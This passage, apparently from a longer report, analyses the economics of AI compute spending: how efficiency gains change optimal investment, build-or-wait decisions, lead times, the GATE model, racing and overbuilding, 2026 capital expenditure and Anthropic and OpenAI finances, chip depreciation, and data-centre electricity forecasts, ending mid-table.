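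If value grows with the logarithm of effective compute, then V = v ln(AC) = v ln A + v ln C. A given proportional gain in efficiency, A, therefore adds the same value however much compute, C, the company owns. Another unit of compute is worth v/C, so the company buys until v/C equals the price, p. Its best spending, pC, then equals v regardless of A, so the breakthrough makes the company richer without changing how much compute it should buy.

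If value grows as the square root of AC, so that V = v√(AC), another unit of compute is worth v√A / (2√C). Setting this equal to the price per unit, p, gives the best amount of compute, v²A / (4p²), which rises tenfold when A does.

If value has a cap and the company has already reached it, additional effective compute is worth nothing. The company needs only enough chips to stay at the cap, which is now a tenth as many as before.

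| How value grows with effective compute | Best spending before | Best spending after | Effective compute after (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the logarithm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| As the square root | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Capped, with the cap already reached | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Speech transcription could be close to the capped case, since few customers would pay more for a program that makes one mistake in a million words instead of one in a hundred thousand. Even there, lower prices might attract enough new customers to keep the chips in use.

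The square root is the case θ (theta) = 0.5 of a more general rule in which V is proportional to (AC)^θ. If θ is below one, the best spending grows as A^(θ/(1−θ)). A tenfold gain in efficiency then raises it 2.2-fold if θ is 0.25, tenfold if θ is 0.5 and 10,000-fold if θ is 0.8. Nobody has measured θ well enough to tell which of these is closest. If θ is above one, each extra dollar earns more than the last, and only the supply of money and chips limits spending. Altman's claim that value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps implies that θ eventually exceeds one.

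All of these value functions are compatible with the same loss curve. At an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute. Each halving adds the same amount of value in the logarithmic case and multiplies the value by ten in the square-root case. Ever larger budgets can therefore be justified even under a power law with steeply diminishing returns, while a sudden jump in efficiency can lower the best level of spending.

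### Whether a lead in compute keeps its value

A company also has to consider whether rivals that spend less will catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with a "meek" one, whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the meek developer's effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

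The team proves that the gap between the two eventually closes on any performance measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, given some conditions on the shape of the curve, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Very few useful measures grow that slowly.

Suppose that the meek developer's effective compute triples every year and the frontier developer's grows ninefold, that both start from the same point, and that the scaling exponent is 0.15. If a model's error rate on each step of a task is proportional to its reducible loss, its time horizon is roughly inversely proportional to that loss.

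| Year | Gap in reducible loss (start = 1) | Time horizon, fixed budget (start = 1) | Time horizon, growing budget (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 27 | 729 |

The gap in loss is widest after about four years and then shrinks, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing. Fogelson's team describes two software engineers who would read these results differently. One checks the AI's code at regular intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each interval, so that engineer gains nothing more once the success rate reaches 100%. The other wants to give the AI the longest possible job and will always gain from a larger model.

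In chess, convergence has gone so far that a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion. A buyer who only wants to defeat people therefore has no use for a supercomputer, though one is still useful against other chess programs. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out such contests, in which the whole reward goes to the best model, however small its lead. They also assume that everyone gets access to better methods, but companies can keep some of theirs secret.

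Investing in a temporary lead can still be worthwhile. Chips last only a few years, so a company doesn't need a permanent advantage if it earns enough from them before its rivals catch up. But it has to keep reinvesting to renew the lead, and the case for doing so weakens as its customers' needs approach a limit.

### Building now or waiting for evidence

So far the company has known how efficient its methods are. In practice, it has to order buildings and chips before it knows whether the old trend will continue. Consider another illustration, in which a data centre costs 100 and returns 90 if the old trend holds or 200 if progress shifts to a faster path. If the chance of a shift is q, the expected profit from building now is

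100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10

This is positive when q is above 9%. So a company can have good reason to build even if it thinks a shift is unlikely, because it stands to gain ten times as much as it could lose.

Waiting may be better still. Suppose a company that waits until the outcome is clear avoids the loss and still makes 60 of the 100 profit if progress shifts. Waiting then has an expected profit of 60q. Building now is better only if 110q − 10 is greater than 60q, so q must be above 20%. At 15%, the expected profit is 6.5 from building now and 9 from waiting.

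| Profit that waiting keeps if progress shifts | Chance of a shift above which building now is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 60 | 20% |
| 90 | 50% |

This threshold depends on how fast the company could build later, how many customers it would lose in the meantime, and the assumption that faster progress makes the data centre more valuable. Suppose instead that half of all shifts make the data centre obsolete, so that it returns only 40. The expected profit from building now falls to 30q − 10. Waiting is worth 30q, because the company builds only when the shift is favourable. Building now is therefore worth 10 less than waiting, however likely a shift is.

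Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* similarly argues that people who expect rapid progress have more reason to worry that new models and designs will make today's data centres out of date. They might therefore buy land and power first and avoid committing to several years of capital expenditure at once. Sequoia sees the disagreement over spending as being about how fast to spend rather than how much to spend eventually.

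### Lead times and spending in steps

The longer construction takes, the later a company that waits for proof will get its capacity, and the further ahead a company that doesn't wait must forecast. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and that building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Starting from around $10 billion, two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion, while fivefold growth a year would bring it to only $250 billion. Amodei said that buying $1 trillion of compute would bankrupt the company even if revenue reached $800 billion.

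Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Bigger projects take longer because they run into slower parts of the supply chain.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
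| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI also expects uncertain returns to make investors spend in stages. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost almost $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. An investor could instead increase spending tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to do it again. An investor who stopped after the first step would have risked about $100 billion.

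Investing in stages takes time. An investor who waited for a $30 billion project to finish before starting a $300 billion one would need six to eight years for both. If OpenAI's stock of compute, which Epoch AI put at over $15 billion, kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI moves that date to about 2035 to allow for longer lead times. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of OpenAI's chips.

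The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and Epoch AI accepts that the extra delay could be much smaller than its estimate. The slowdown is also hard to see so far, since the largest American technology firms expect to roughly double their capital expenditure in 2026.

How much an investor learns from each stage of investment depends on how AI progresses. If progress follows a power law, investors use each stage mainly to find out what customers will pay. Epoch AI notes that a reliable scaling law for economic value would remove even that reason to wait before investing more. If the process behind progress is changing, each stage also tests whether the old curve still predicts progress, so skipping a stage is riskier.

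### The model behind a $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI has also produced one of the largest estimates of how much the world should be spending. Its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third combines AI, people and ordinary capital to calculate economic output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research.

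The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise once effective compute passes a threshold, E₀, and reaches 100% at a higher level, T. In between,

share = s + (1 − s) × (log E − log E₀) / (log T − log E₀)

where E is the effective compute behind the best model, including an allowance for longer reasoning, and s is the share at the start. Each tenfold increase in E therefore automates the same additional share of tasks, until none are left. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI has mastered.

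Tasks depend on one another, which limits the benefit of automating only some of them. At the default setting, unlimited AI labour on a third of all tasks would raise the economy's combined labour input only about 1.9-fold, because people would still have to do the rest. Even so, growth in the simulations exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks.

A single imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise consumption over time, discounting the future at 5% a year. With the default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute much of this to the potential payoff. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. If AI captured all of it and cost nothing to run, a $25 trillion investment that brought full automation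 forward by six months would break even.

Steady progress is enough to justify this enormous spending if the planner is sure that it leads to full automation. The figure doesn't depend on runaway research feedback. Research in GATE becomes harder as technology improves, and Potlogea and Ho say the model can't produce the kind of software explosion usually described.

That certainty is one of several strong assumptions. The model also assumes that the planner counts benefits that would go to competitors and customers, that AI can replace manual workers without robots, and that training data never runs out. Epoch AI tested two of the assumptions by having the planner count only a tenth of the effect of research spending and assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks. Undervaluing research alone barely changed the first year's investment. Both changes together cut that investment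 from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times what companies were spending.

Epoch AI doesn't treat these figures as forecasts. *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, calls an immediate allocation of 20% of world output to AI unrealistic, and the model's documentation warns that some results may come from errors in the program's search for the best plan. Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly why investment is so much higher in the model than in reality. They suggest that regulation, taxes and the cost of robots may discourage investors, or that investors can see a mistake in the model. They still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little, though they would weigh it against AI's harms.

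Lead times are another reason to doubt the result. GATE makes chips more expensive when spending rises quickly, but it doesn't represent the years needed to build factories one after another. No planner could have spent $25 trillion usefully in 2025. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of full automation than about how much anyone should spend next.

GATE separates the effects of better software, which makes every installed chip more productive, from those of better chip designs, which help only those who buy new chips. The economist Ben Golub praises this distinction in a review of the model. It helps clarify the choice between building now and waiting. A company that expects a breakthrough in algorithms has a reason to own chips when it arrives, provided that extra output is still valuable, while a company that expects much better chips has a reason to wait for them.

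### What a chance of a boom does to spending

Economists can also work backwards from spending to the beliefs that would justify it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an AI sector whose productivity occasionally jumps. Firms have to choose their capital before they know whether a jump will come. The capital they want is proportional to

z × (1 − q + 1.93q)^1.5

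where z is current productivity and q is the chance of a jump in the following year. The 1.93 is the factor by which a jump would raise output before firms had time to add capital.

The five largest American builders of AI data centres are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. For that spending to break even, AI productivity must already have risen about 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in 2028 firms see a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. The capital they want would rise by 78%, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion, before anyone knows whether the jump will happen.

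If the jump comes, the firms invest $5.8 trillion in 2029, and if it doesn't, they invest $0.7 trillion to replace worn-out equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that the chance of a jump falls to 4% a year in 2030. If none has arrived by then, the firms own about two thirds more capital than they want. The model assumes that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so the firms could eliminate the excess by buying nothing for nearly two years. Excess buildings and power plants would take longer to clear because they last much longer than chips.

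The calculation shows what firms would have to believe, but not whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or several firms could each be building for the same customers. They also give reasons firms might invest too little, such as cautious managers or a wish to protect a monopoly. The model is also biased because the capital that firms want always rises in proportion to productivity. A breakthrough can therefore never lead them to buy fewer chips, whereas in the capped case it would.

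### How racing leads to overbuilding

Competition can make spending sensible for each company but excessive for all of them together. Suppose five companies are competing for a market worth 100, and each one's market share equals its share of total investment. Each will invest 16, the point at which another dollar of investment wins one dollar of sales, all of it from rivals. Together they spend 80, though the market would be worth 100 however little they spent.

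Real investment also makes products better and cheaper, so some of it benefits everyone. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models firms competing for a few dominant positions, with parameters based on company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract less extra use. In such a market, new capacity does more to move customers between companies than to serve new ones.

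The companies in this model commit money early to gain a head start, often with borrowed money or through deals in which they invest in one another. Both practices make a bust more likely. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised chips when few others want them, which pushes down prices and deepens everyone's losses. One firm's failure can also spread to those that own part of it or depend on its payments.

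A race reduces what a company can keep by waiting. In the build-or-wait example, if waiting preserves 20 of the 100 profit instead of 60, the threshold for building now falls from 20% to 11%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, the race to deploy artificial general intelligence. Each competitor assumes that its rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting leads either to the rival's victory or to a disaster that would harm both. Raising the risk of disaster doesn't slow anyone down. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which the level of risk does matter. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and they can race forever only if the shared risk is low.

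A firm that already dominates its market has the opposite incentive, because new capacity lowers the price of what it already sells. *AI for AI* (2026) models this effect for electricity supply to data centres. In the model, the firm invests when supply is short and demand is high, but stops once more capacity would take too much revenue from its existing plants. An AI company with few rivals could hold back for the same reason and build less than its customers would benefit from.

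Debt also changes who takes the risk. Suppose a lender finances the whole data centre in the example at 10% interest and can claim only what the project earns. The lender loses 10 if the old trend holds and gains 10 if progress shifts, so it should lend only if the chance of a shift is above 50%. The borrower gains 90 if progress shifts and loses nothing otherwise, so it will want to build however small the chance.

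## What companies are spending on compute and what it earns

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Since July, all but Microsoft have raised or maintained their spending plans for the year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

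| Company | Spent in third quarter ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 210 | at least 630 | 720–740 |

Guidance for 2027 is still vague. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, which would be 35 to 39% more than in 2026.

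Oracle told investors in December 2025 to expect about $50 billion of spending in the year to May 2026. Adding that brings the total to $770–790 billion, close to the $800 billion a year that people often quote for the sector. The figures match partly by luck, because the total includes some spending that isn't on AI, and leaves out smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51 billion was for its cloud business. Adding what AI laboratories pay for compute would count some spending twice, because much of that is rent on the same chips.

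### Chips, buildings, research and inference

Alphabet gives the clearest split between short-lived and long-lived assets. About 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last seven to 40 years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. The two figures can both be right because an expanding company pays for buildings before it fills them with equipment.

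Laboratories divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, so research and development took about 60% of the total. OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax used most of their research compute for experiments. In Epoch AI's estimates, final training runs took about 10% of research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was in that range, final training runs took 6 to 14% of all its compute. Scaling laws describe those runs best, so they apply directly to only a small part of a laboratory's compute spending.

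They cover even less of what the cloud companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half. New hardware is also improving fastest at serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of AI compute, grew 2.6-fold.

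### Why a chip's useful life decides whether it pays

A company that buys a chip pays for it at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, depreciation lowers its reported profit by $10 billion in each of those years, even though it has already spent the cash. A company can therefore report healthy profits during a building boom while running short of cash.

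Suppose a company spends $100 billion, split between chips and buildings in the same proportions as Alphabet's spending, and the buildings last 20 years. The table shows how yearly depreciation depends on how long the chips last, and how much cash the whole investment must bring in each year, after running costs, to earn a 10% return.

| Useful life of chips | Yearly depreciation ($bn) | Yearly cash needed for a 10% return ($bn) |
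|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 4 years | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| 3 years | 23.4 | 30.2 |
| 2 years | 34.3 | 41.6 |

A chip's economic life ends when customers will no longer pay enough to use it, which may happen long before it breaks. Its earnings may also shrink gradually. A chip that costs $100 and earns the same amount each year for six years has to earn $23 a year to return 10% a year. If better chips push its rent down by 30% a year, it has to earn $43 in the first year for the same return, and by the sixth it earns $7. Straight-line depreciation would still charge $17 every year, so the accounts would overstate profit in the early years and understate it in the later ones.

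Better hardware shortens a chip's earning life, while better algorithms lengthen it only if lower prices bring in enough extra use.

Old chips seem to be holding their value for now. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute on short-term contracts costs "significantly more" than compute on multi-year ones. Short-term capacity would probably be cheap if there were a glut. But an investor who expects level earnings over six years gets more than two fifths of the chip's value from the last three, and the rental market in 2026 is weak evidence about the market in 2030.

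### Revenue and margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, twelve times what it was a year earlier. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute and infrastructure spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and subtracting the second quarter's spending gives the first quarter's.

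| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about 1.7 | −0.6 |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned only about 70 cents per dollar spent on compute. That figure rose sharply up to June, then fell part of the way back. From the first quarter to the second, compute spending rose by about $2.3 billion and revenue by $6.8 billion. From the second to the third, compute spending rose by roughly $4.4 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion.

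Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, even though it excludes share-based pay and the donation charge. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

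OpenAI has not published a comparable filing. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 lost for every dollar of revenue. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft.

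Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon sells access to an Anthropic model, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. A $10 sale would therefore have added $10 to Anthropic's revenue but $2 to OpenAI's, even if both made the same profit on it.

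### Long commitments and borrowed money

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

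Spread evenly over 20 years, the total would come to $45 billion a year, but the payments are concentrated in certain years. They include up to $120.5 billion for compute from SpaceX by 2029, and $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases under a plan for Anthropic to equip its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In October, Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts and noted that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of it ($441 billion).

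Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments than it has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice. If a rival found a much more efficient method and cut its prices, Anthropic's revenue could fall within weeks while its compute rent stayed the same.

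Anthropic has large financial reserves. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale. Its suppliers could also provide financing, with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders, landlords, customers and competitors, so if its sales disappointed, they could lose an investment, a tenant and a borrower at once.

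The big cloud companies used to pay for construction out of their profits, but that is getting harder. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Raising their spending from $730 billion to a trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow for the year. To cover that, they will need much higher income from their existing business, or they will have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

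Capital expenditure also leaves out some obligations that work much like debt. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors supply the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will pay rent starting in 2028 and 2029. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

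### How much revenue the spending needs

In September 2025, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that meeting demand for AI would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year by 2030. Cloud companies can sustain roughly $1 of such spending for every $4 of revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue. It could identify $1.2 trillion, by assuming that companies moved their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. The difference is Bain's shortfall of $800 billion. (The sector's capital expenditure happens to be about the same figure, but one is missing revenue and the other is money spent.)

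Spending already exceeds Bain's assumption. At Bain's ratio of spending to revenue, about one quarter, the four companies' $730 billion would require about $2.9 trillion of revenue. But that ratio comes from mature businesses, and a company that expects to double in size can reasonably spend a larger share of its current revenue on construction.

JP Morgan took a different approach two months later. Its analysts calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, in perpetuity, to return 10%. An investor who wants 10% a year for ever will pay ten times the yearly profit:

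investment justified = yearly profit / 0.10

If all $650 billion were profit, it would justify $6.5 trillion of investment. If half went on electricity, staff and replacement chips, the rest would justify $3.25 trillion, which the four companies would spend in about four and a half years at their 2026 rate.

The result depends heavily on how long chips last. With Alphabet's proportions, the $730 billion spent in 2026 has to bring in about $139 billion a year after running costs if chips last six years, and about $221 billion if they last three. If running costs take half of revenue, 2026's spending alone requires annual sales of $278 billion or $442 billion, respectively.

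Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, compared with $5.5 billion a year earlier. That is about a tenth of JP Morgan's $650 billion figure, and Anthropic's revenue was very small when the bank made its estimate. Anthropic alone would reach $650 billion in a year and a half if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in a little over three years if it doubled every year, though it expects its growth to slow. OpenAI's sales also count towards the target, as do cloud companies' sales of their own AI services. The rent that cloud companies collect from laboratories does not count, because the laboratories pay it out of their sales. Revenue has grown much faster than a sceptic in 2025 would have guessed, but the amount needed has grown too.

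### What the companies say they are betting on

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company is spending in response to customers. He believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double it, and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's remarks to investors. Meta is relying on better efficiency. It says Muse, its AI system, is very expensive to run but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

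Anthropic comes closest to betting on a change in how AI progresses. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In its November filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

The figures best fit demand for inference. Anthropic paid a premium for compute it could use immediately, and Microsoft cut its plan because deliveries were late, not because demand was weak. The figures poorly fit a strict power-law plan, in which companies buy chips mainly for ever larger training runs, because those runs use so little of the total compute. Anthropic devoted 60% of its compute to research in 2025, which is consistent with a bet on a phase transition, but any company competing on model quality would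 also spend heavily on research.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough test of Altman's claim that value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence. If revenue rises as effective compute to the power θ, the claim implies that θ is above one. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. With a 2.7-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and last year's twelvefold growth in revenue, θ is about 1.05. With Ho's tenfold efficiency gain, it is about 0.7. Allowing for cheaper chips would lower both estimates. In the third quarter alone, revenue grew more slowly than compute spending, so θ was below one even assuming no gain in efficiency. The test is crude because part of Anthropic's growth came from businesses adopting models that already existed, and some may have come from customers switching from rivals. Research spending also takes time to produce revenue.

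### What share prices and spending can't reveal

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were clearly keen, but the price doesn't show what they expect. Before the sale, analysts anticipated a value of up to $2 trillion. One buyer could justify that value by being nearly certain that the business is worth $2 trillion, and another by seeing a 10% chance that it becomes worth $20 trillion and a 90% chance that it fails. The first might be relying on steady demand and the second on runaway research feedback. A third might think that AI will create little new value and that Anthropic will take most of it from competitors.

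Capital expenditure is just as ambiguous while chips are scarce, because a company that wants $300 billion of equipment but can get only $200 billion will report the same spending as one that wanted only $200 billion. Delivery delays can make a confident company look cautious, and a sudden rise in spending may mean only that a supplier has caught up.

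## How much electricity to build for, and how early

AI companies can't make money from chips without electricity to run them, and arranging a new grid connection can take longer than the chips' useful life. Utilities and power-plant builders therefore have to estimate now how much electricity AI companies will need in the early 2030s.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

A data centre's size in gigawatts (GW) is the most power it can draw at any moment. Its consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh) is the energy it uses over a period. The size depends on three numbers:

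power = chips × watts per chip × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Cooling uses most of the rest. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts PUE at 1.1 to 1.2 in the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 in older ones.

If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of memory and networking, 550,000 chips draw 825 megawatts. The whole site then needs about 1 GW at a PUE of 1.2, or 1.3 GW at a PUE of 1.6. Better cooling can't bring the total below 825 megawatts, because PUE can't fall below 1.

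A 1 GW site running at 80% of capacity uses about 7 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). At the same rate, 50 GW uses about 350 TWh. New sites may use much less at first, because operators install servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they immediately need.

### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global demand. US data centres now use about 4.5% of the country's electricity, according to Marshall (2026) in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory, expect them to use 649 TWh in 2030 (*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*).

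EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives a similar range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). EPRI and Epoch AI had earlier forecast the power needs of AI data centres alone in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). Walton (2026) reports the highest figure for 2030, from the energy research firm BNEF, in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*.

| Forecast | Covers | Recent level | 2030 |
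|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, world | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused data centres, world | about 150 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centres, US | about 4.5% of electricity | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | All data centres, US | 4–5% of electricity | 9–17% |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, August 2025 | AI data centres, US | 5 GW | over 50 GW |
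| BNEF, July 2026 | All data centres, US | – | about 118 GW |

At 80% utilisation, BNEF's 118 GW would consume about 830 TWh a year, close to the top of the Berkeley range. Epoch AI's 50 GW would consume a little over half of the Berkeley total, which is plausible because Epoch AI's figure leaves out ordinary data centres.

The IEA and Berkeley forecasts are harder to reconcile. Data centres now use about 485 TWh worldwide, roughly 200 of it in the United States and 285 elsewhere. If American use reached Berkeley's 649 TWh in 2030 and world use reached only the IEA's 950, the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, barely more than now. Unless nearly all the growth happens in the United States, either the IEA's forecast is too low or Berkeley's is too high.

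Forecasts also change faster than anyone can build power plants. In April 2025, BNEF expected American data centres to need about 78 GW in 2035. It raised that forecast to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW in July 2026, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). BNEF's chip-based model reaches 207 GW in 2033. A gas turbine ordered after the first forecast would still not have been delivered.

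### The assumptions behind the spread

The IEA bases its forecast on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. It assumes that shortages will slow growth, so it expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple in five years, or grow about 25% a year. Their use grew by 50% in 2025. If that pace continued, they would use about 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects all data centres to use together.

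Epoch AI extrapolates from trends in chip production and spending, and from other forecasts. Going from 5 GW to 50 GW in five years requires growth of about 58% a year. Epoch AI calls this plausible but doesn't model in detail whether the power could be supplied.

For single training runs, Epoch AI breaks the growth into parts:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

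Longer training runs need less power because they spread the same work over more days. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, chips becoming 1.4 times as efficient and runs 15% longer, power grows 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. Over five years, power grows 52-fold at the lower rate and 205-fold at the higher one, which accounts for the fourfold spread in Epoch AI's forecast that the largest run will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

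Over longer periods, how much electricity to build for depends more on how much AI people will want. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to a model of the American energy system and finds that changing the assumed response to electricity prices moves demand by no more than 5%. Changing how strongly AI use rises with income puts mid-century demand anywhere from 56% below the baseline to 146% above it. But the baseline grows by only about 3.5% a year after 2030, so it doesn't account for growth continuing at today's rate or for a sudden change in what AI can do.

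### Lead times and working lives

Companies can buy chips about six months ahead, but they have to commit to power much earlier. The table combines the IEA's lead times with Epoch AI's figure for chips. The working lives of the power equipment are rounded typical values.

| Asset | Lead time | Working life |
|---|---|---|
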